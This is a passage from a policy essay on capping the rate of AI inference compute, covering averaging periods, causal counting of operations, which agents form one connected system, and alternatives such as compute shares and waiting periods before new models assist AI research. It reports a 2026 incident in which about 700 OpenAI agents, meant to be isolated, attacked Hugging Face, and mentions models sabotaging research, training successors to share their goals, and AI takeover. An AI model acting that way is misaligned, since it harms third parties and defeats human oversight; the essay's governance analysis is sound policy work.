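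| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 hours |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 days |

If the rate is averaged over a long enough period, the cap limits only the total compute used and no longer gives people time to intervene. If the law averaged over a day, a million H100s could legally finish a project of 10^23 FLOP in 100 seconds instead of 17 minutes. The averaging period should therefore be shorter than the time supervisors need to notice a problem and stop the system.

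A very short averaging period, by contrast, would penalise harmless bursts. On faster hardware, the agent might write its 50,000 tokens in ten seconds and then wait 490 seconds for a program to finish. Its average rate would still be 10^13 FLOP/s, but it would run at fifty times that rate while writing. One solution is to set two limits, a higher one for any single second and a lower one for any ten minutes.

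The period should also be rolling, so that the cap applies to any ten consecutive minutes. With fixed periods, an operator could run at ten times the cap during the last minute of one period and the first minute of the next, and still comply in both.

### Cached inputs and discarded attempts

Operators cache the model's intermediate results, or keep them in memory, so that the model doesn't have to reread the same long document before every output. Without a cache, the agent would use 9.8 × 10^15 FLOP to reread its 100,000-token document before each output, twice as much as it uses for its own reasoning, so its rate would be three times as high for the same outputs. With a cache, the reading counts once, when the chips do it.

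In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, leaves out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, because they do not make the model more capable. The European Commission (2025) also leaves them out in its guidelines on general-purpose models. But they count under Aguirre's causal test, since an error in the repeated calculation could change the output. Counting them is probably better for a rate cap, because an inspector does not have to find out why a chip performed an operation, and operators have a reason to avoid repeating work unnecessarily.

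Discarded attempts matter more because they can improve the result. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts in parallel, each of 50,000 tokens, and a program picks the best. All ten belong in the graph, since the program would have picked any of the other nine had it been better. The total is 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, and the rate is about 10^14 FLOP/s. The European Commission applies the same logic to model-generated training data that the developer does not publish. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on puzzle-solving models, likewise counts every run of the model, including those on abandoned branches.

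The answer is less clear when a person does the choosing. In Aguirre's scheme, if a developer trains several models and discards some on the basis of human judgement, the computation used to train the discarded ones does not count towards the model that remains. The European Commission has a similar exclusion for computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". The exemption should not extend to answers, because the system produced all ten within the 500 seconds, whoever chose between them. If it did, a company could pay someone to click on the best of ten and report a tenth of the rate.

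A meter can also miss attempts that leave no trace in the data. Suppose a thousand machines search for a flaw in a program, each sends a message only if it finds one, and one succeeds. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that in their design, the log attached to that message would cover only the machine that sent it, not the 999 that found nothing. By the causal definition, all thousand count, because any of the others could have changed the result by sending a message.

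The opposite error is counting the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the data back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000. In their design, each chip therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work has reached it, and updates an entry only when a higher figure arrives. For a cluster of a million chips, this log would take up about 30 megabytes.

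A safety filter that can block an answer belongs to the answer's causal graph, so its compute counts toward the rate. The Frontier Model Forum treats training differently: it considers a chat model and a separately trained safety filter to be two models, and would not add their training compute together. If the filter is as large as the agent's model and reads every token, it roughly doubles the rate. An operator near the cap could then speed up its product by removing the filter, so the legislature might want to exempt monitoring. It would have to define the exemption narrowly, or operators would describe ordinary parts of their systems as monitors.

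### How long until the rate cap meets the cumulative cap?

A chain of outputs running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, or sooner if the cumulative cap also counts training. The time left after training is

T = (10^27 − training compute) / 10^20 seconds

A model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP could run at the full rate for only 23 days before reaching the cumulative cap. The agent in the example, running at 10^13 FLOP/s, would take about three million years to reach it, so the cap would constrain only very large systems.

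How long such a system may run also depends on which earlier training the law counts. For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre counts the training of the original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, which learns by imitating a larger one, he counts the training of both. The European Commission leaves out the larger model's training. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to distill a model from one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The smaller model could run at the full rate for 45 days by Aguirre's count and 115 days by the Commission's.

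The case for including the larger model is that it supplies much of the capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the computation used to train the larger model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) supports including inference, the other part of Aguirre's total. It argues that any compute-based measure of performance should count inference because developers can trade it against training.

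The difficulty is record-keeping. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asks regulators to stop requiring developers to track the computation spent on synthetic data. It argues that this computation has no direct connection to the data used in a large training run, since developers are unlikely to use everything they generate. Under the causal test, the computation spent on discarded data still counts if a program did the filtering. But the objection shows how much a developer would have to record, and the developer would have to trace the computation back through every earlier model.

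### What should restart the count?

The tracing stops at a significant human change, so once a person makes one, earlier inference no longer counts and only the training remains in the total. This could give an operator near the cap months more running time, but Aguirre does not say what makes a change significant.

Typing "continue" should clearly not be enough. Correcting a few sentences of the agent's plan should not be enough either if the agent keeps its files, because they contain months of its own work and still shape what it does.

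A rule based on how much of the input people write would not help much, because a one-line instruction can completely change what an agent does. European regulators use a quantity threshold to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification has to use more than a third of the original training compute. A similar rule for agents might require people to write a third of the input. For an agent with 300,000 tokens of notes, that would mean 100,000 tokens of human writing, about the length of a novel, and hardly anyone would write that much.

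The causal test would work better if applied to each part of the input separately. A brief that a person wrote would add no earlier inference to the count, but a file that the system wrote would add all the inference that led to it, whatever instructions came with it. The count would restart only if someone read the results, understood them and wrote a new brief without handing the old files back. This agrees with the European Commission's exclusion for lessons learnt by humans. It would also require a person to follow the work, which is much of the reason for limiting the rate. The obvious way to cheat would be to hire people to retype or paraphrase the files.

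An agent that browses the web poses a further problem because it will read pages that other models wrote. The European Commission does not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. If the same exclusion applied to agents, an operator could avoid counting the computation behind its agent's notes by publishing them and letting the agent read them back.

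Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could confirm that people produced the outside data, and the counting system would check that it received the same data. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that provably existed some months earlier. Small amounts of data could enter without explanation, as long as the system recorded the running total. In their example, work halts at 10^26 FLOP and can resume only after three months, so reaching 10^27 FLOP through ten restarts would take at least 30 months.

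The delay avoids any argument about what counts as significant, but it works less well with Aguirre's numbers. A system could run at the cap for up to 116 days, wait three months and start again, and so would still run more than half the time.

David Dalrymple (davidad) uses a fixed date instead. *Compute Thresholds* (2023), his proposal for limiting large training runs, counts every computation in a run's history back to September 2021, including those behind the earlier models it depends on. Data that provably existed before then needs no further accounting. A date is easier to check than human authorship, but the rule suits training better than deployment. An agent that answers questions about this week's news has to read text written after 2021, and the operator would have to account for the origin of all of it.

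### Actual operations or the chips' top speed?

Once the law has settled which computations belong to an output, one way to count the operations is to count those in a single run of the model and multiply by the number of runs. *Flow Reasoning Models* describes profiling one run with a software counter and multiplying the result by the number of runs each puzzle needed. The researchers had to switch off an optimisation that merges the steps of attention, because the counter missed some of the multiplications when it was on. An operator that left the optimisation on would report too few operations.

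Another method uses the chips' rated speed, as in Aguirre's approximation for steady inference. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a similar shortcut for training, which multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. But chips run far below their peak when generating text. If the agent had two H100s to itself, their combined peak would be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, some 200 times its actual rate. Providers narrow this gap by serving many users on the same chips.

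Peak speed is still useful as a first check, because it requires only a list of the operator's hardware. If the combined peak of all the operator's chips is below the cap, none of its systems can exceed the cap. If the combined peak is above the cap, the regulator has to find out how many operations the chips actually perform. For training, the Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests starting with a rough hardware estimate, then calculating more precisely if the estimate is close to the threshold.

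The standard must also define one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that some software counters treat a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers usually count two. If the law did not specify which count to use, an operator could choose the lower one and run twice as fast under the same cap.

The measurement would also need a permitted margin of error. The European Commission allows developers' estimates of training compute to be off by up to 30%. Under the same rule, a system reported at 10^20 FLOP/s could be running at 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and it would reach 10^27 FLOP in 89 days instead of 116. The Frontier Model Forum allows simplifications in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5%.

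### Should all number formats count the same?

Operators often convert a trained model to shorter numbers, for example from 16-bit to 4-bit, because this makes it cheaper to run and usually reduces quality only a little. The law could count every operation equally, as the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission do for training, or it could count operations differently depending on the length of the numbers.

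In *Compute Thresholds*, davidad proposes weights that rise slowly with bit length. A 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7 of a standard FLOP, an 8-bit one as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33. He calls these figures negotiable and suggests basing the final ones on evidence such as training runs that differ only in number format. A steeper alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits, as in the chip ratings used in US export rules.

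The choice would affect the agent's 50,000-token output as follows, if davidad's weights applied to additions as well as multiplications.

| Counting rule | 16-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation counts as one | 4.9 × 10^15 | 4.9 × 10^15 |
| davidad's weights | 5.9 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^15 |
| Weight proportional to bits (16-bit = 1) | 4.9 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^15 |

Under davidad's weights, an operator that switched from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could produce about 1.7 times as many tokens per second without exceeding the cap. With weights proportional to bits, it could produce four times as many. If the shorter numbers barely affect the quality of the text, most of that increase is extra AI work, which the cap is supposed to limit. Equal counting allows no such gain, so it suits an inference cap better.

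Equal counting works only if the law measures the operations a system actually performs. A cap on peak speed would still have to specify a number format, because the same chip has a different peak for each format. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the American executive order of 2023 did not specify a format for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

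## Whose computation counts: one chain of outputs, one system or a whole provider?

Even with an agreed way to count operations, a regulator has to know whose operations to add together. The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is about ten million times the rate of a single agent, but only half the rated speed of a large data centre. The cap could affect nobody or several of the largest AI companies, depending on whose operations are counted together under the law.

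Aguirre uses three units without choosing between them. His definition of the rate applies to a series of outputs. His approximation for a network running steadily uses the speed of the whole cluster. His RT-4 tier applies the limit to "any model", which would presumably include every running copy of the model.

The cluster approximation is accurate only if the whole cluster is working on one task, and commercial clusters rarely are. Providers process users' requests in batches, so that a chip fetches the model's weights from memory once and applies them to many requests. If a cluster running at the cap serves a million unrelated users equally, each user's outputs take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the approximation would overstate each user's rate by a factor of a million.

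The causal definition does not fully separate these users either. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally alters a word of the answer. Since Aguirre counts any computation that could have changed an output, one user's request could belong to the causal graph of another user's answer. A statute should ignore such accidental effects and count only computation that carries information into the output.

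### How much work fits under the cap?

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty. Article II of the treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, the cap corresponds to about 101,000 H100s running at full speed.

The agent in the previous section used a model with 49 billion active parameters, as many as Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026. At 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the cap allows about a billion tokens per second, enough for ten million streams of 100 tokens per second. This estimate leaves out the compute used for attention and discarded attempts.

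The figure of ten million streams assumes that the law counts the operations chips actually perform. If the law counts the chips' rated speed instead, and they reach 30% of that speed while serving users, the cap allows about three million streams. A model with ten times as many active parameters would reduce either number tenfold.

### What would the cap bind?

The following estimates assume that each agent writes 100 tokens per second without a break.

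| Unit | Example | Rate with 49 billion active parameters (FLOP/s) | Rate with 490 billion (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | One agent | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Customer | A company using a trillion tokens a year | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Connected system | 1,200 agents | 1.2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Connected system | 30,000 agents | 2.9 × 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| Data centre | 200,000 H100-class chips, at rated speed | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 |
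| Provider | All Google products, spring 2026 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

A single stream of outputs from one agent stays far below the cap. Even if a company made the agent a thousand times faster, it would have to become another ten thousand times faster to exceed the cap.

Large customers are also far below the cap. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. To average 10^20 FLOP/s on the 49-billion-parameter model, a customer would need to process about 32,000 trillion tokens a year, nearly as many as all of Google's products were processing in spring 2026. Even at a peak of a hundred times its average rate, a customer processing a trillion tokens a year would use less than 1/300 of the cap.

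Counting compute by customer is convenient because providers already keep accounts, but an account can cover much more or much less than one system. A software company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is one customer with perhaps a million unrelated users. A research group with accounts at two providers counts as two customers, even if all its agents work on the same problem.

Data centres are the smallest of these units to exceed the cap. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in March 2025, when Aguirre published his essay. The two chips have the same computing speed, so Colossus had a rated speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, twice the cap. If it ran at 30% of that speed, it would have performed about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is within the cap.

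Data centre boundaries are also a poor way to define a system. Google sells a network that, according to Pichai, lets customers join a million AI chips at several sites into "a unified supercomputer". If each chip were only as fast as an H100, their combined rated speed would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. A cap on each data centre would miss a system spread over enough sites and would limit unrelated customers who share a large site.

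A cap on each provider's total computation would already be close to binding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in spring 2026 that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 1.2 billion per second. If the average token came from a model with 49 billion active parameters, Google was running at about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Google runs models of many sizes, so the average could easily be different. With 10 billion active parameters, the rate would be a quarter of the cap, and with 490 billion it would be twelve times the cap.

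The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected to an earlier total of this kind because it mostly reflects computing effort rather than real usage. That isn't a problem for a compute cap, which should count computing effort. But the estimate is too high if the total includes many cached tokens, because reading a token from a cache takes far less computation than processing a new one.

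Outside developers send part of this traffic through Google's programming interfaces. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai's October figure for that part as nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier and 40% more than in the previous quarter. Processing them with the 49-billion-parameter model would use about half the cap. Two more quarters of 40% growth would bring this traffic to the cap, even without counting Google's own products.

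Under a provider-wide cap, Google would have to turn developers away once their unrelated jobs together reached the limit, while ten smaller companies could together run ten times as much. Aguirre does not seem to want this, since he writes that his limits would leave "plenty of room for an enormous AI and AI hardware industry". A provider-wide cap would make more sense if the aim were to limit the total amount of AI work in the economy, though a national total divided among providers would do that better than the same ceiling for every company.

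Counting computation per model has similar problems. If only the developer runs the model, the total would rise with the number of customers, and the developer could split that total by releasing two nearly identical models. Nobody could add up the computation used by all the copies of an open-weight model.

### Two large groups of agents

The remaining unit is a group of agents that affect one another's work. It best fits Aguirre's concern that superintelligent systems could "form aggregates that are much larger and more effective than collections of humans". It also follows from his causal definition, because if one agent's message changes what a second agent produces, the first agent's computation counts toward the second agent's output.

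Two cases from 2026 indicate how large such groups have become. In the first, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, with 700 agents taking part in the attack.

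At 100 tokens per second each, 1,200 agents generate 120,000 tokens per second. With the 49-billion-parameter model, that takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. OpenAI's models may well be larger, but with ten times as many active parameters the rate would be 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/850 of the cap. Whatever the model's size or the number of tokens, each of the 1,200 agents would have needed 84 H100s to itself, all running at full speed, for the group to reach the cap.

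The second case is the agents Anthropic runs internally. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. At the same speed, they would produce three million tokens per second, which would take 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the smaller model and 2.9 × 10^18 with the larger. The larger model would therefore use about 3% of the cap. Reaching the cap would take more than three H100s per agent, with every chip running at full speed.

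The number of decisions agents make suggests that the assumed speed of 100 tokens per second is too high. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. At the assumed speed, an agent would write 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for each decision. The real number is probably lower, because agents also spend time waiting for programs to finish.

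Agents might use more computation for reading than for writing. Suppose each agent reads 100,000 tokens of notes and code before every decision, and its operator caches none of them. Each agent would then process another 1,250 tokens per second, and the whole group would run at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s with the larger model, before counting attention. Caching would avoid most of the computation for reading, and anyone paying for 30,000 agents has a strong reason to use it.

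In 2026, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is 34 to 8,500 times these groups' estimated rates, while the rates of a large data centre and a large provider are around the cap or above it. At its present level, the cap would mainly restrict companies with many customers or many chips. If the law applied the cap to connected systems instead, neither kind of company would have to slow down.

Aguirre's lower thresholds would hardly affect the two groups either. He wants stricter hardware verification for clusters that reach 10^18 FLOP/s. The July group stays below that speed with either size of model, and Anthropic's group exceeds it only with the larger one. Both groups are below 10^19 FLOP/s, the maximum rate allowed under the safe harbour for small systems, which also requires developers to meet the limit on training.

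To slow a group like the one in July, a legislature would need a cap of about 10^16 FLOP/s if the agents used the smaller model, or 10^17 if they used the larger. That is the full speed of ten to a hundred H100s, which many companies can afford. Aguirre could fairly reply that he designed his cap to prevent superintelligence, and that 1,200 agents of the 2026 kind do not amount to one. But his cap would also allow about a million agents using the larger model to cooperate on one project.

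If the law counts attempts written during training as outputs, the first connected system to reach 10^20 FLOP/s may be a reinforcement-learning run. The copies of the model that write the attempts need not exchange messages, but the next weight update uses all their results, so each copy's work affects what the others do in the next step. A run that used all of Colossus at 30% of its rated speed would perform about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and newer clusters are larger.

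### What makes a system connected?

The draft treaty offers one model for a legal definition. *Article II* treats chips as a single networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together". The treaty covers any such cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, such as three servers in one building with eight H100s each.

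A broad test suits a treaty meant to keep track of chips, because including too many does little harm. For a rate cap, the first two criteria, location and bandwidth, would group the wrong things. Grouping by location would count unrelated customers together if they rent machines in the same building. Bandwidth helps identify large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange huge sets of numbers, but agents can cooperate by sending text, which needs almost no bandwidth. If the 70,000 messages in the July incident averaged 4,000 characters, a link of 25 gigabits per second could have carried all of them in about a tenth of a second.

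The third criterion is closest to what a rate cap needs, but *Article II* does not explain what "working together" means. For agents, the obvious signs are shared memory, messages, a common goal and a common operator. Each is useful but would give bad results on its own.

Shared memory means a store, such as a folder or a database, that one agent can write to and another can read. Agents editing the same program share memory even if they never message each other. A reference work that agents can only read should not count, since they can't use it to pass information to each other. The weights of a finished model should not count either, because otherwise every copy of the model would belong to one system. But if the operator keeps updating the weights with what the copies learn while working, they are shared memory too.

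Messages are easier to log, and they can reveal a connection that the operator did not plan. OpenAI had meant to keep the 1,200 agents isolated, so a definition based on the intended design would have treated them as 1,200 separate systems. The legal definition should therefore be based on the messages agents actually exchange.

It also needs a minimum amount of contact. If a single email were enough to join two systems, a purchasing agent at one firm and a sales agent at another would become part of the same system, along with everything else either had contacted. In a large network with random links, a substantial share of the members form a single connected group once the average member has more than one link. Within a few weeks, much of the economy could be one system in breach of the cap. The law could avoid this by requiring, for example, that text from other agents make up at least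 a tenth of what an agent reads during the averaging period, so that old contacts stop counting.

Agents that never communicate can still count as one system if they share a goal. The previous section's thousand machines do, because they all search the same program for a flaw, although only the successful one sends a message. But goals are hard to observe, and two rival drug companies may want to cure the same disease without sharing any work. A better test is whether the same person or program hands out the tasks and collects the results, because that leaves records.

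A common operator is the easiest sign to check. "Operator" should mean whoever sets the agents' tasks, because if it meant the company hosting the model, the cap would become a cap on providers. Even then, the test may group too many agents together. Anthropic's 30,000 agents have a common operator, but some of them probably work on unrelated projects.

The law could presume that all agents working for one operator are a single system, unless the operator's logs showed that they shared no writable memory, exchanged almost no messages and took their tasks from different sources. This follows Aguirre's rule that a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. Agents working for different operators would count as separate unless someone showed that they were exchanging a lot of material.

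Under this definition, the 1,200 agents form one system because they exchange messages. Google's API customers count as separate systems, however many chips they share. Anthropic would have to show which of its agents worked separately, but only if all 30,000 together exceeded the cap.

Once the members are known, the regulator should add up the operations they all perform during the averaging period. Aguirre's formula is applied to one output at a time, and it can overstate the rate when one agent sends a message to another. If an agent works for ten hours and sends its findings to a second agent, which replies one second later, the formula counts all ten hours of computation as if they had been done in the one second before the reply. The reply's calculated rate is then 36,000 times the first agent's, although both agents worked at a normal speed.

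Monitors need an exception too. An online monitor checks each of the Anthropic agents' actions before the agent can carry it out, but that alone should not link every agent on the platform. A monitor should count as a link only if it does more than allow or block actions and passes information from one agent to another.

An operator near the cap might still split a project among several groups of agents and have an employee carry the results between them. The test for restarting the count could also be used here, so the groups would count as one system unless the employee wrote new instructions without passing on the files. In that case, the project could move no faster than she could read.

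## What would a rate cap cost, and would another limit do the job better?

Under the rate cap, an operator loses time when its agents have to wait for an employee to finish reading. Who else is affected depends on whose computation the law adds together. If the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to each connected system, it affects almost nobody in 2026, since the large groups of agents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably ran at a few per cent of it or less. If it applies to each provider's total, ordinary customers face higher prices or refused requests.

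### Slower projects and dearer answers

The main drawback of a lower cap on connected systems is that large projects would take longer. Suppose a drug company wants its agents to use 10^25 FLOP looking for a treatment. At 10^20 FLOP/s the search takes 28 hours. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a level that might have slowed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it takes more than three years. The company could divide the search among separate systems, but none of them could build on what the others found unless a person passed on the results. Someone designing a weapon would face the same delay, and regulators could not exempt the drug company without examining the purpose of the work.

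A provider-wide cap would also hurt people who make small requests. On the earlier estimate, Google's traffic from outside developers would reach the cap after two more quarters of 40% growth. After another year at that pace, developers would want 3.8 times as much as Google could legally supply. Google would have to turn away about three-quarters of the demand or raise its prices until demand fell that far. If demand were inversely proportional to price, prices would have to be 3.8 times as high.

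Google could reduce the cap's effect by serving smaller models or shortening their reasoning. The cap would therefore do the most harm where people want a large model to reason for a long time, and the least where a small model already does well enough.

A limit on training takes nothing away from customers on the day it starts. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November and that its products stayed on schedule. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because index funds had to buy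 the stock that day. A binding cap on inference, however, would have cut revenue at once.

### Who would hold the allowance?

When a cap makes a service scarce, the companies still allowed to sell it can charge more. Under a provider-wide cap, Google would sell less but might earn more on each token, and companies well below the cap would gain the customers it turned away. So an equal cap for every company favours smaller rivals. If the government instead handed out allowances according to past use, the largest companies would keep their share and newcomers would have to buy allowances from them.

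Companies would lobby hard over that choice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic is engaged in regulatory capture, meaning it wants to write rules that hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. His argument would apply less to individual allowances, because few outsiders follow how a quota is calculated.

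*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, argues that if a limit treats every frontier company alike, a government cannot easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A uniform rate cap has this advantage too, but would lose it once officials set a separate figure for each company.

### Monitoring also runs on inference

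Providers use AI models to check other models' work, and those checks take computation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later AI Futures proposal, gives an example of how a company might divide its chips. Serving customers takes 19% of the computation, and classifiers that look for misuse take 4%. When Larsen and Dean shift computation towards customers, these shares rise to 51% and 11%. In both cases the classifiers use a little over a fifth as much computation as the service they check.

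These are illustrations, not measurements, but they suggest that a provider at the limit could serve about a fifth more customers by removing its safety filters if the law did not exempt them.

### What would inspectors have to see?

A meter on a chip needs to record only operations and times. To decide which agents belong to one system, an inspector needs much more extensive records, showing who gave the agents their tasks and how much of each other's work they read. At a company that sells access to the public, some of those records are customers' private conversations.

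Larsen and Dean's plan would create records of this kind for a different purpose. Each company would log the hours used by every job on its chips and, depending on the type of job, details such as the user, model, data and transcript. The public would see only percentages, which an independent auditor would verify. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that careless auditing through network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, could compromise users' privacy. It suggests AI systems could help with the auditing, since a company can wipe their memories afterwards. People would still have to trust the auditing model and whoever chose what it could report.

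An accurate rate meter would expose some of the intellectual property that AI companies want to protect. Anyone who knows how many operations a model performs and how many tokens it produces can get a fair estimate of its active parameters by dividing operations by tokens and halving the result. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully done so, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

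### Where would the idle chips go?

A company could use the chips that an inference cap leaves idle to train new models. Suppose its chips can perform 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in practice, and the law caps its total inference at 10^20 FLOP/s. With the remaining 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, it can complete a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

Aguirre's cumulative cap would stop a training run above its limit but not a series of runs below it. The company could train a new model of just under 10^27 FLOP every month, or use the chips for thousands of small experiments in search of better algorithms. A cap that restricts only inference could therefore speed up the development it is meant to restrain. It could also lead the company to rent out its spare chips, within export rules. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) explains that the United States extended those rules in November 2026 to cover Chinese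 firms' remote use of advanced chips.

This displacement would probably shrink with time. Companies buy new chips partly with inference revenue, so a binding cap would leave them less money for the next data centre. They would have more computation for training over the first few months but might have less after several years. The early effect is what matters to anyone worried about the next few years. A cap on connected systems, at its present level, avoids the problem because it forces hardly any chips out of inference.

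Idle chips create a different danger. The AI Futures Project warns that an international slowdown could build up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that nobody is using to improve AI. If the agreement collapsed, companies could start using all of it for AI development at once.

### A minimum share for customers

The AI Futures Project would push computation toward inference instead of capping it. In August it proposed that frontier companies be required to spend at least 70% of their computation on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would turn the rule into a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any chips its customers did not need.

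For the company with 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 5% is 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 15 months instead of 29 days, even if the company did no other research. The two approaches also conflict if a legislature adopts both. If the same company could spend no more than 10^20 FLOP/s on customers, and had to spend at least 70% of the computation it uses on them, it could use only about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in all. It would have to switch off more than two-thirds of its capacity.

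The share rule treats outside inference as the safe use because it brings in revenue without directly improving the next model. A company could get round this by buying training data that an outside firm had written with the model, or by training on the logs of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and give auditors wide access inside the company. But the rule doesn't limit what customers do with the model. A customer could run a million agents on one project, and the computation would help the provider meet its quota.

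The safety share relies on publication because safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. A company that used this share to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors. Publication might also make the research less useful, since companies would avoid using their latest code in it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the share at about 5% and raising it as the rules improve.

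In its model, the AI Futures Project assumes that the shares apply once AI has fully automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumes that the safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. Most of the extra time comes at fairly low capability levels. The group considers this a weakness because it thinks time is more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and can do more useful safety research.

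Larsen and Dean consider a simpler version, in which companies limit capabilities research to 15% of their computation from January 2027. The share is 64% in their example of present practice, so that would be a cut of more than three quarters. They roughly estimate that the limit would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year, and they think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

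A share is easier to measure than a rate in some respects. Larsen and Dean count hours of chip time, adjusted for chip quality, so nobody has to agree on what one operation is or when an output begins. But the auditor has to classify each job, and Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities research has no precise definition.

### A budget for each task

Aguirre's cumulative cap is far too high to stop someone from making up for less training with extra inference, so a legislature might separately limit the inference used for each task. A limit of 10^21 FLOP, for example, would let the 49-billion-parameter model process about ten billion tokens per task. AISI estimates that a week-long cybersecurity task takes billions of tokens, so this limit would allow such a task but stop one several times as large.

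A system running at Aguirre's rate cap would use up this budget in ten seconds. The budget therefore limits extra inference much more tightly than his cap does, though it lets a system use the whole amount in a burst too short for anyone to follow. Inspectors would also need to know where one task ends and the next begins. An operator could split a large project into a hundred small tasks, and inspectors would need a history of each result to see that later tasks had built on earlier ones.

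### Keeping new models out of AI research

The law could limit which models a company uses for AI research, rather than how much inference it uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should assist with this research. In its modelling, progress is faster than under the share rule at first, and slower once models are more capable. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

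Amodei proposes a shorter wait in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", his essay of 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the essay's five principles for American legislation. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

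Amodei calls the 14-day trial a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. The rule forbids only one use of inference, for a fixed time. Despite the name, it does not limit how fast the model runs or how many copies there are. TechTrenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and an outside auditor applying the nine-month rule would have to make a similar judgement.

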